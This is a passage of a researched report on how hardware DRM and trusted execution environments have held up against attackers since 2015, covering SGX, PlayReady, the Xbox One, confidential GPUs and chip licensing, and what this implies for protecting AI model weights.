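The rules bind these companies because they have signed licence agreements with Microsoft. A company that ships a weak player may be liable for breach of contract. Its more immediate worry is probably that its televisions cannot get 4K films without the right certificate. The television's owner is not a party to these agreements and has no contractual duty to keep the chip intact.

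Manufacturers bound by contract are still tempted to do the minimum. Anderson recalls that buyers preferred DVD players that let them turn off region codes, so every manufacturer wanted to sell the second least secure player on the market. Customers would be happy, and Hollywood would blame the maker of the least secure one. He similarly complains that a sensible vendor will choose the least demanding laboratory to evaluate its product's security. Letting companies assess their own products saves time and money, but it makes the certificate weaker evidence of security.

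The licence server enforces the rules after a device has been sold. Companies that run PlayReady servers must update their revocation lists frequently. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a compromised player can be barred from getting licences for new films, and that content owners can refuse to supply players that have not been updated recently. Microsoft also gives players individual keys, so that breaking one does not automatically break the rest, and keeps a team to respond to breaches. Microsoft therefore shares authority over the system it maintains with the services, whose servers refuse keys, and the studios, which can insist on stricter terms for their own films.

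This is more flexible than AACS, whose licensing body had to put each revocation on newly pressed discs. SL3000 also forbids rolling the update process back to a less secure state, which would let an owner undo a security fix.

### Degrees of tamper resistance

A TEE in an ordinary processor mainly defends against software, and an owner who opens the case may be able to reach signals and components that software outside the TEE cannot. A secure element is harder to attack physically because it keeps its processor and memory on one small chip, often beneath a mesh of fine wires that detects cutting. A hardware security module, a sealed computer that banks use to handle customers' PINs, gives stronger protection than either, and the better ones erase their keys when someone tries to open them.

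The IBM 4758 was the leading commercial module of the early 2000s and the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest physical-security level in FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. IBM enclosed the electronics in aluminium shielding to block revealing electrical signals, then wrapped them in a membrane containing four overlapping conductive patterns. It embedded the whole assembly in a material chemically similar to the membrane, which made the conductive paths hard to find. Cutting into the module was meant to break a path and trigger a circuit that erased the keys.

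IBM had proposed classifying attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders or funded organisations, and it designed the 4758 to stop the last group. Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and students at Cambridge worked hard to break it and never found a way through the hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could use permitted commands to extract PINs or keys. The level 4 certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware. A strong enclosure around an AI model would likewise be of little use if an attacker could get the approved software inside to output the weights.

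Secure elements have a weaker record. In 2001 Anderson wrote that no known technology could make a smart card resist a skilled and determined attacker. The pay-TV and banking industries kept working on the problem, and in the following years an attack might have taken a year and cost over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 attackers were catching up again. Chinese companies were charging about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a chip's circuits, or roughly $30,000 for a typical card, and Anderson expected the cost of cloning to keep falling. Outsiders could also rent a machine for editing chip circuits for about $100 an hour instead of buying one.

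Playback devices got the cheaper kinds of protection partly because of price. Anderson compares a smart card at $2 with the 4758's successor at $2,000, which is more than most households would pay for the television itself. Tamper-responding modules are also difficult to ship and support. Those that destroy their keys when they get too cold can't safely travel by ordinary air freight, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and several that Anderson's group bought online were dead on arrival. A bank has trained staff who can reload the keys, whereas a shop selling televisions would have to deal with angry customers.

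The studios also had less to lose from a break-in to one player than a pay-TV operator did from a break-in to one card. Counterfeiters could use the shared key from one card to make hundreds of thousands of others, each of which received every future programme. A streaming device has its own keys, and the streaming service can stop supplying it once someone notices the breach. The attacker keeps the films that the device has already unlocked, but copies of those may be circulating anyway. An AI developer cannot assume that its loss would be as limited, because a break-in to one server could expose the whole model.

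Anderson did not expect physical protection to improve much as security chips spread to more products. Anderson thought that manufacturers would spend only what they needed to meet certification requirements, and that engineers would have to build systems from chips whose keys an attacker could extract with some effort.

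## 2015 to 2026: how hardware DRM held up

The effort needed to defeat hardware DRM has varied widely since 2015. University researchers obtained the keys to 4K Blu-ray discs using an ordinary PC that lacked a security update, while Microsoft's Xbox One games console went more than twelve years before anyone publicly broke its hardware protection. Streaming devices seem to fall in between, but they are harder to judge because people who break their protection often don't disclose it.

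Whether a DRM system has succeeded also depends on what the rights holder wanted from it. A studio may want to stop any readable copy from ever escaping, or only to delay copies until the film has earned most of its money. Or it may accept that skilled people will get copies and try only to keep ordinary customers within the rules. A system can do badly at one of these goals and well at another. For example, a film could reach pirate sites within a day of its release while nearly all of the streaming service's subscribers kept watching it in the official app.

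### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, uses a newer version of AACS. Attackers had defeated the original version by finding keys in the memory of PC players. The new AACS rules let a PC play the discs only if it had a working SGX enclave, the TEE in Intel's processors. According to *SoK: SGX.Fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only PC program licensed to play them.

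Older software players shipped with their AACS keys built in, but PowerDVD downloaded them from CyberLink's server. An enclave on the customer's PC sent the server an attestation, and the server returned the keys in encrypted form. The enclave then stored them so that only CyberLink's enclaves could read them. AI developers now propose much the same sequence for model weights.

The trouble came from security updates. Researchers kept finding flaws in SGX, and Intel responded with new microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. SGX is supposed to be safe even from a malicious operating system, so Intel could not rely on Windows to install the fixes. It sent them to PC and motherboard makers, who put them into updates for the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. A bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so each manufacturer had to check every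 update for every product. The owner then usually had to install it by hand. Windows could also load the new microcode, but too late in the start-up process to change the attestation result.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delays by collecting every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. These contained about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of those were the first to fix one of six major SGX flaws on a particular product.

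| Type of update | Fastest median | Typical | Slowest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX fixes, counted from public disclosure of the flaw | 25 days (HP) | 52 days | 125 days (Lenovo) |
| All Intel microcode, counted from its first appearance in any BIOS update | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 61 days | 329 days (Lenovo) |

Manufacturers hurried security fixes, but attackers still typically learned of a flaw almost two months before a fix was released. The figures also understate the delay, because they leave out products that never received a fix and count an update from the day the manufacturer published it, whether or not anyone installed it. Makers of ordinary software release fixes sooner. In an earlier study that van Schaik and colleagues cite, developers had released a fix by the day of disclosure for 78.8 per cent of flaws.

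Attestation correctly marked a PC without the fixes as out of date, and CyberLink could have refused to send that PC any keys. But CyberLink's server accepted outdated PCs. The need for SGX already excluded many computers, and, as *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains, making home users install BIOS updates before they could watch a film was impractical.

Van Schaik and colleagues took an outdated PC of this kind and used a publicly known attack to extract the keys it used to sign its attestations. They could then make a program running outside SGX look genuine, and CyberLink's server sent that program real disc keys. They used the disc keys to play an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX, and they could have copied discs too. They owned the PC but did not need to open its case. SGX.Fail notes that exploiting SGX's vulnerabilities does not take a sophisticated laboratory.

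Stealing an attestation key is worse in one respect than stealing a film's key, which decrypts only that film. Someone who can forge attestations can keep requesting whatever the server sends to trusted machines until the server stops accepting them. Van Schaik and colleagues advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different AACS keys, and to use a tracing feature in AACS 2.1 to identify which group's keys had produced a pirated copy. CyberLink could then revoke those keys for future discs without cutting off the other groups. They thought CyberLink was unlikely to stop trusting unpatched PCs.

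### A service that could afford to refuse

Van Schaik and colleagues also examined Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to hide its users' transactions. Every participating computer kept the same master key in its enclave, so extracting the key from one computer was enough to expose everyone's transactions. The researchers extracted it from a server they had bought and registered on the network. The flaws they used had been public since 9 August 2022, but Intel did not plan to make unpatched machines fail attestation until 7 March 2023.

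Secret Network's developers moved much faster. The researchers alerted them on 1 October, and by 4 October the developers had stopped registering new machines. They began readmitting unaffected types of processor on 2 November. Intel brought its own date forward to 29 November for some machines, and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

The difference from CyberLink was probably due largely to the people affected. The registration freeze turned away newcomers, who could wait, whereas a freeze at CyberLink would have stopped customers from watching discs they had already paid for. Most of the people running the network's machines were also technically capable. An AI developer with a few dozen corporate customers might find it easier to insist on prompt updates than CyberLink did, though a bank that depends on the model every day would also object to losing it.

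Refusing new keys did not protect the keys already on people's machines. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, and an attacker needed only one. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine in August or September could keep its encrypted copy of the master key and extract the key months after the freeze. The developers later replaced the master key, which protected future transactions but not past ones. Weights that a customer already holds in encrypted form would be similarly exposed if the customer kept an unpatched machine and its stored key.

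### Intel drops SGX from consumer processors

Intel removed SGX from its Core processors for PCs, starting with the 11th generation, but kept it in server chips. In a support article last reviewed in April 2022, Intel told customers that computers with the newer processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, though ordinary Blu-ray discs still worked.

The people who lost out were mostly lawful buyers. Someone who replaced an old PC with a faster one could not play their 4K discs on the new one, even with the same disc drive and licensed copy of PowerDVD. They had to keep the old PC or buy a dedicated player. Anyone with extracted keys was unaffected, because the software that van Schaik and colleagues had adapted did not need SGX.

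The withdrawal also made it harder for CyberLink to improve its security. Its 4K customers now all had older processors, and many of those processors could not regain trusted status because of SGX's accumulated flaws. If CyberLink had accepted only fully trusted machines, it could no longer have told customers whose machines were rejected to buy a newer PC.

The studios and CyberLink had tied the discs to a feature that only Intel controlled, and Intel chose its processors' features for its own reasons. A company that licenses an encrypted AI model depends on others in the same way, because the model will run only while the chip maker supports the enclave and the developer's server accepts it.

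### The PlayReady certificate leak

In the summer of 2025, somebody published a list of PlayReady certificates on GitHub. It included certificates for SL3000, the hardware level that services require for 4K films, and for the weaker SL2000. TorrentFreak first reported the leak on 30 July in *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*.

Because licence servers rely on these certificates, a pirate with a genuine SL3000 certificate and its associated secrets may be able to pose as an approved television and receive the 4K key, even on a computer with no protected hardware. Sound TEEs in everyone else's televisions would not prevent this. TorrentFreak said that pirates could potentially use the certificates to decrypt and redistribute high-resolution streams, but did not report how many films, if any, had leaked this way. Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate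 Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025) noted that the source of the certificates was unknown.

Microsoft sent GitHub, which it owns, a takedown notice saying that the materials "allow bad actors to pirate PlayReady protected content", as quoted by TorrentFreak. GitHub removed the list and two copies of it. The notice also confirmed that the certificates were real.

The notice did not mention the SL2000 certificates, which were still online when TorrentFreak published its report. But in December 2024 Microsoft had asked GitHub to remove SL2000 material, describing it in the same words (Microsoft 2024). Microsoft answered no on the form when asked whether it had technological measures controlling access to its work. GitHub dealt with at least part of that request under its own ban on sharing unauthorised licensing keys.

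Amazon indefinitely suspended at least one Prime Video account that used the leaked certificates, for breaking its terms of use, which forbid bypassing DRM. TorrentFreak reported similar bans for users of another circumvention tool. Amazon did not explain how it had identified these users. Unlike disc makers, a streaming service requires customers to sign in and request each film's key from a server, so even a player with a convincing certificate leaves a record of what it requested and from which account.

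### Revocation in practice

Microsoft has to revoke a stolen PlayReady certificate to make it useless, because takedown notices and account suspensions leave it working. Microsoft owns the authority that issues these certificates and can revoke them when it needs to keep the system secure, according to its *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*.

How many customers revocation harms depends on what leaked. Microsoft can revoke a single television whose secrets have leaked, affecting only its owner. But if the secrets belong to a manufacturer and cover a whole model, revocation could take 4K films away from every household that owns one. Microsoft and the streaming services would then have to choose, as CyberLink did, between tolerating a known weakness and punishing customers who had done nothing wrong. A software update with new secrets might spare those customers, if the manufacturer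 still supports the model and can deliver the secrets safely.

Revocation also works only if the server can tell the compromised player from others. Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024) reported that PlayReady relies on a single root key. Microsoft had signed certificates in Windows PCs and in set-top boxes from the broadcaster Canal+ with the same key, and licence servers did not authenticate clients by default. The research firm said this allowed arbitrary clients to gain access to a licence server. Microsoft did not consider this a bug. A service can reduce the risk with its own checks, such as a customer login, but the finding suggests that not every service will have added them.

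Legal enforcement also helps protect DRM. GitHub received 645 claims in 2025 that projects on its site circumvented some form of technical protection, over 40 per cent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The figure covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't measure how often video DRM fails, but it suggests that rights holders still depend on having circumvention tools taken offline, as they did after the release of DeCSS.

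### Has anyone broken the top streaming levels?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly known class break of Widevine L1 or PlayReady SL3000. The 2025 leak was narrower than a class break because it consisted of particular certificates that Microsoft could revoke. Measured by class breaks, the hardware levels have done much better than CSS or the first version of AACS.

However, the lack of a public break is fairly weak evidence that no private one exists. A pirate group with a working method has good reason to hide it, since publication would invite revocation. At the end of 2021, ripping tools for Widevine that could download high-definition video from Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon appeared on GitHub. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, complained to GitHub on 31 December. Most tools of that kind had already been circulating elsewhere, often in private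 groups, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Takes Down Widevine Dump Forks Following MPA Complaint* (2022).

Professional researchers withhold their methods too. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, by Security Explorations, describes the firm's dealings with Microsoft in 2024 over flaws in PlayReady's largely software-based protection on Windows. The firm disliked the terms of Microsoft's reward programme and worried that handing over its tools would put its future work on Windows at risk. It told Microsoft it would publish in a way that would not let readers exploit the flaws immediately.

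TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* observed in April 2025 that content protected by Widevine ends up on pirate sites "almost without exception". This could happen even if Widevine's top security level is sound, because services also send lower-resolution versions to devices with software protection. A pirate who just wants a watchable copy can decrypt one of those, and Google had been fighting a public tool for doing so since 2020.

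Streaming DRM plainly does not prevent every leak. Its hardware levels may still delay the best copies or limit how many people can make them, but there is little public evidence of how much. Settling that would require figures on how soon 4K copies of protected films appear and which kind of device they come from.

### The Xbox One

A games console is a tougher test of hardware than a film player. A console maker often has millions of customers who own the machine, can open it, and would save money on every game if they could defeat its protection. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, noted that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. Chen had worked on security for the Xbox One, released on 22 November 2013, and explained that Microsoft designed it to resist an owner with physical access. A console has to protect Microsoft's games from its owner,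 unlike ordinary PC security, which protects the owner from outsiders. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a similar talk by Chen, compares the job to building a shelter on "hostile territory".

Microsoft and the chip maker AMD designed a custom processor for the console. An owner can remove or replace the other parts, so Microsoft assumed that nothing read from the flash storage, the hard drive or even the working memory could be trusted. This is a much stricter standard than the film industry's requirement that attacks be difficult for a typical consumer.

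Microsoft also prepared for the failure of some of its defences. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected and signed each layer of the system software separately and tied the layers to keys that changed over time. Breaking one version therefore did not let an attacker decrypt later updates and games. AACS LA had wanted much the same for discs, but its licensees had to rewrite their players after each break. Microsoft could replace every critical piece of code except the boot ROM, a small program that is built permanently into the chip and starts the rest of the system.

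In 2024, two researchers released an exploit that gave owners full control of the part of the Xbox that runs apps. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it did not let owners pirate games, because those ran elsewhere in the system. Microsoft fixed the flaw, blocked the app that the exploit used and removed it from its store, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

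In early 2026, a little over twelve years after the Xbox One went on sale, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen explained at a conference how to take control of the console through its boot ROM. TechSpot called this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Schneier reported in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) that it was a complete compromise, which allows unauthorised code to run at every level and games and firmware to be decrypted. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update, because the vulnerable code is part of the silicon.

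The attack is inconvenient because it requires opening the console and soldering equipment to its circuit board. Gaasedelen had to build special instruments to develop it. It works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later One S and One X, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody might make the attack easier to use by turning it into a ready-made chip for owners to install. But most buyers had already moved on to newer consoles, so TechSpot thought the practical threat to Microsoft might be limited.

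Princeton CITP's model of AACS can be used to estimate the value of the delay. If a game's revenue declines exponentially, with most of it coming in the first two years, a game on sale when the console launched would have collected 1 − e^(−12.3/2), or about 99.8 per cent, of its protected value before the 2026 attack. A game released two years before the attack would have collected 63 per cent. These figures understate the DRM's success, because the model assumes that piracy ends all remaining sales at once, while few owners will solder their consoles to play pirated games.

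### How much credit the hardware deserves

The Xbox One's twelve-year record is impressive, but the console may have faced less determined attackers than its rivals did. Kotaku relays an argument from the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer that Microsoft removed a common reason for hacking a console. From 2016, a developer mode let owners install their own apps, including emulators that run old games, so hobbyists who wanted only that did not need to break the security. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so it offered attackers a larger audience.

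Hackers broke the protection on Sony's consoles sooner than the Xbox One's. Chen counted the PlayStation 4 as a success in 2019 because nobody had cracked it to enable piracy, but Kotaku reports that people considered it jailbroken, meaning freed from the maker's restrictions on software, by 2016. The disagreement may be partly about whether a jailbreak counts if it works only on certain software versions. In September 2026, *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (Harper, 2026) reported a public jailbreak for many versions of the PlayStation 5's software. That console had been on sale for less than six years, so it would be unwise to treat the Xbox One's twelve years as typical of hardware protection.

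Xbox games are also released for the console only in protected form, while streaming services offer the same film on old laptops, phones and televisions whose protection varies widely in quality. Microsoft could concentrate on one machine that it had designed from the processor up. It could also update that machine's software itself, whereas Intel had to wait for PC makers to distribute updates for SGX.

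### Keeping ordinary customers within the rules

Companies that sell anti-piracy services no longer talk much about stopping every copy. *Why Streaming Antipiracy Needs to Move From Reactive to Preventive* (Scardilli, 2026) reports on a talk by Maria Malinkowitsch of Verimatrix, who spoke of reducing the number of pirates to "a chasable amount". *It's Time to Win Back Viewers in the Fight Against Illegal Streaming* (Sterkers, 2026) proposes making illegal streams worse to watch and replacing them with messages that encourage viewers to return to lawful services. Both proposals work mainly through the network and assume that somebody has already bypassed the protection on a device. The goal is realistic, although vendors also have an interest in promoting it because it requires their services.

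Of the three measures, the record supports this one best across different products. DRM of any strength prevents a typical subscriber from simply saving a film as an ordinary file, and hardware-enforced DRM makes it harder for someone to give that subscriber an easy tool for doing so. PowerDVD's customers could not casually copy 4K discs, even though specialists could extract the keys. Few enough people used stolen certificates that Amazon could find and suspend them.

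The evidence is mostly indirect, though. Nobody has shown how many subscribers would copy films if services dropped hardware protection and kept everything else the same. People can already find pirated versions of most films, and many pay anyway because a subscription is convenient or because they want to obey the law. Some subscribers would probably not copy films even without hardware protection, though studios might credit the hardware for their restraint.

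The Xbox One is strong evidence that hardware can delay leaks, but the other cases offer much less support. The Xbox One's delay depended on hardware that Microsoft designed for the purpose and controlled throughout its life, and on a product that was losing commercial value the whole time. Nothing in the record suggests that hardware can prevent leaks indefinitely. An eventual leak matters little for a film once most people have paid to see it, but a developer who mainly worries about a dangerous model reaching the wrong hands would care about the first leak, even if very few customers could cause it.

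## 2019 to 2024: the same hardware reaches the data centre, and the DRM comparison is drawn

Cloud computing gave TEEs a second market after home video. A company that rents a server from Amazon, Google or Microsoft doesn't control the building or the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines and can normally read their memory. Cloud companies hoped TEEs would win over customers who did not want their provider to be able to read their data. In 2019 Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and the Linux Foundation founded the Confidential Computing Consortium, according to a history by Ryan Hurst on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

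### From enclaves to whole virtual machines

SGX was awkward for servers. At first it could protect only 128 MB of memory, and programmers had to split each application into a part that ran inside the enclave and a part that ran outside. According to RAND, the weights of the largest models took up terabytes by 2024, thousands of times more than the original 128 MB.

AMD and Intel therefore built TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into one without rewriting it. The processor gives each of these confidential virtual machines its own temporary key, which it uses to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt data coming back.

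| Technology | Date | What it isolates | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 2015 | Part of one program | Memory that other software cannot read |
| AMD SEV | 2017 | A virtual machine | Memory that the hypervisor cannot read |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2021 | A virtual machine | The same, plus defences against altered memory |
| Intel TDX | Announced 2020 | A virtual machine | Memory that the hypervisor cannot read or alter |
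| NVIDIA H100 | Early access 2023 | A GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Encrypted link to the processor and separate attestation |

AMD's first version, SEV, kept the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory but not from tampering with it, for example by replacing current data with an old copy. SEV-SNP added protection against such tampering. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes SEV-SNP as treating the hypervisor as fully untrusted, and lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the cloud providers that use it.

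### How a GPU joins a processor's TEE

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. If a TEE covered only the main processor, the weights would be unprotected on the GPU. Academic researchers had been designing GPU TEEs since at least 2018, but they could not change NVIDIA's closed hardware, and one team could test its design only in emulation. NVIDIA built the protection into its H100, which it called the first confidential computing GPU. NAND Research's *Research Note* reported the feature's general release in April 2024.

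The H100 can run in confidential mode only with a confidential virtual machine protected by a technology such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The account below draws mainly on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it.
2. A security processor inside the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's control software before running it.
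3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both sides use the secret to calculate keys for the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs an attestation with a key that traces back to an identity NVIDIA fixed in the chip during manufacture. The main processor signs another attestation covering the virtual machine.
5. A verifier checks both. If both pass, the developer's key server can send the key for the weights.

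The verifier needs both attestations because the virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does. A genuine GPU would not protect the weights if the owner had tampered with the virtual machine.

The weights then have to cross PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU, which anyone who controls the server may be able to monitor. The driver encrypts the weights inside the virtual machine and copies the encrypted data to a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU reads the data from there and decrypts it internally. HDCP similarly re-encrypts a film before it is sent over the HDMI cable, but the H100 also has to prove which software it is running.

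The weights are readable inside the GPU while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues think that anyone who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its design stops such an attack.

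A developer also has to take much of this on trust. NVIDIA has published few details of the system, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it from patents, public code and intercepted messages. They could not tell for certain which of two security processors produces the GPU's attestation.

### Hurst's reuse argument

Hurst sees a recurring mistake in the history of security hardware. Engineers design a technology for one threat model (a set of assumptions about who will attack and how), and companies then use it against other threats because it already exists. For example, text messages came to be used for login codes, although criminals can take over a phone number. Similarly, Intel designed SGX mainly to protect films and other content on a desktop PC, and cloud companies adopted it for servers that strangers share.

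Sharing creates opportunities for side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from its indirect effects, such as small changes in how quickly the processor fetches data. On a cloud server, an attacker may be able to run a program on the same processor core as the victim. Hurst lists five assumptions that fail in the cloud:

- The attacker does not share hardware with the victim.
- The machine's owner is not the adversary.
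- Nobody can extract or replace the hardware's root keys.
- Somebody else will work out how to check attestations.
- Nobody will notice the performance cost of security.

Hurst's account of SGX is inconsistent about the machine's owner. Hurst writes that when SGX protects a film, "the attacker is the machine owner", but later writes that early SGX assumed the owner was the user or a trusted IT department. The first description fits the record better, because CyberLink used SGX to hide disc keys from the people who owned the PCs.

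A company that runs encrypted weights on its own server is in much the same position as a PowerDVD customer. It controls the operating system and the hypervisor, and it can open the case. Another tenant on a shared cloud server can usually only run its own programs there. The owner can run the same attacking programs, so keeping strangers off the server does little to protect the AI developer. SGX.Fail describes extracting attestation keys from a PC that the researchers owned.

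Hurst argues that desktop attackers had little to gain, since a successful attack gave them one DRM key or one film. For model weights, what an attacker can gain matters more than the number of tenants. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an attacker with a readable copy of a model's weights has what that money produced.

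There is still a mismatch, the reverse of the one Hurst describes, because a TEE built for a guarded cloud data centre ends up in the customer's own server room. Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for AMD, listed protection only against "offline" physical attacks, such as recovering data from memory chips after someone cuts the power. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) later confirmed that physical attacks were out of scope. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes the H100 as resistant to basic physical attacks on the PCIe link and the server's memory, but a design that relies on AMD's processor also has that processor's limits. Microsoft planned for a hostile owner when it designed the Xbox One, so in this respect a games console is a closer match for the problem than a confidential server.

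Checking attestations should be easier for an AI developer than for most cloud customers. A verifier has to know which values a correct attestation contains, and on a typical cloud server these change with each combination of firmware, start-up software and operating system. Hurst cites a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84 per cent of IT leaders called this their main difficulty. A developer that ships one software package for a few approved server models could keep its own list of correct values.

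### What RAND asked of confidential computing

RAND based its 2024 study of model security on interviews with about 30 experts. It set out five security levels, one for each step on its scale of attackers. Confidential computing enters at level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. RAND attached three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks, which GPU versions then lacked.
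- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's answers and never the weights or their key.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

The condition about where the key originates fits a developer's own data centre better than a customer's. A developer that ships encrypted weights normally creates the key itself and sends it to the TEE after attestation. This doesn't give the customer any extra access, but the developer also has to protect its key server. RAND listed CSS, the DVD encryption system, among systems ruined by the exposure of a secret that did not belong to the victim, in this case a player maker's key.

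RAND also expected confidential computing to need support from other defences. Level 4 calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold if all the others fail. Its measures include guards on every route to the machines, a ban on phones near them, and network connections so slow that only a small part of the weights, perhaps 5 per cent, could leave in a year. A developer can arrange all this in its own building, but on a customer's premises the guards work for the customer, so the developer would depend much more heavily on the TEE.

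For level 5, meant to resist the most capable states, RAND recommended developing a device that could run an AI model and would otherwise be like a bank's hardware security module. It said nobody could achieve level 5 at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 at detailed requirements for that level, also concentrates on AI data centres.

NVIDIA has since dealt with some of the H100's gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs. Encrypting the links matters for large models, which have to be spread over several GPUs. But RAND's condition about physical attacks applies to the whole TEE, and encryption in the GPU does not change the limits of AMD's processor.

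Confidential computing now causes only a small loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the loss in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, written for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. On a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, a well-configured model lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, while training lost 10 to 13 per cent. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent, partly because each command to the GPU had a fixed delay of at least 12 microseconds. In a simplified test that sent about 181 separate commands for each step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal. Combining the commands reduced this to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack, but their results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason for a customer to reject encrypted weights.

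### Locked models and licensed chips

In *Confidential Computing*, a presentation for software developers, NVIDIA said that a model's creator could require the model to run only on confidential GPUs, to prevent unauthorised access by end users. This restriction applies only to the model, so the GPU's owner can still run any other program on the GPU.

Other proposals would lock the chip itself, which would stop or slow down without a current licence, whatever model its owner wanted to run. People often confuse this with locking a model because both depend on secrets that a chip's owner cannot read. A model lock mostly serves the developer, while governments might want chip licences to enforce export controls. A chip licence could also restrict the use of models that anyone can download. An attacker who defeats a model lock gets a file that other people can copy and run elsewhere, while one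 who defeats a chip licence gets unrestricted use of that chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how chip licensing could work. A digital licence permits a fixed amount of computation, a meter measures how much the chip has done, and throttling slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

To allow 30 days of continuous use of a chip that runs at 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, a regulator would issue a licence for about 3.9 quadrillion cycles. The licence would also contain the regulator's signature, which stops the owner from writing a new licence; the chip's identity number, which stops the owner from using one licence on many chips; and a serial number, which lets the chip reject a licence it has already used. The meter could count energy use or memory transfers instead, but O'Gara and colleagues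 cite an argument that clock cycles are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair guide to the amount of AI training.

Because the meter counts work, the chip doesn't need a trusted clock or a constant internet connection. An AI developer could borrow the idea to put a quota on a locked model, perhaps by counting its answers. Keeping the count safe when somebody switches the machine off is difficult, because the chip needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot set back to an earlier value.

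Intel On Demand is a commercial example, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions already present in their Intel chips. It shows that companies will accept locked features in hardware they own. It is much weaker evidence that such locks can resist a determined attacker, because a company that bypassed one would gain only an extra feature and might damage its relationship with Intel.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a way to check a chip's location, which ordinary attestation does not reveal. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives over fibre after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the area. The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The method fails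 if the owner extracts the chip's signing key and uses it on a computer elsewhere.

### The argument over DRM

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed building controls of this kind into AI chips in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that much of the technology was already in wide use. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and games companies use a security chip in PCs to prevent cheating. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years.

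In April, Chris Rohlf, one of the experts whom RAND thanked in its study of weights, published an essay on the CNAS proposal and a similar RAND proposal. Rohlf (2024) wrote that the plans sounded like DRM because they were very similar to it in design and enforcement. The essay is about chips that need licences and does not discuss locking model weights to approved hardware.

Rohlf's main worry was a class break, in which a single flaw in code shared by every chip would let an attacker compromise them all. Rohlf wanted the effort of an attack to grow with the number of chips, for example by requiring the attacker to extract a different key from each one. Repairs would also be difficult, because the chip's holder might not want them. CNAS had suggested that a chip could be designed not to work until its owner installed the latest security update, but Rohlf still expected updates to be harder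 than for ordinary software.

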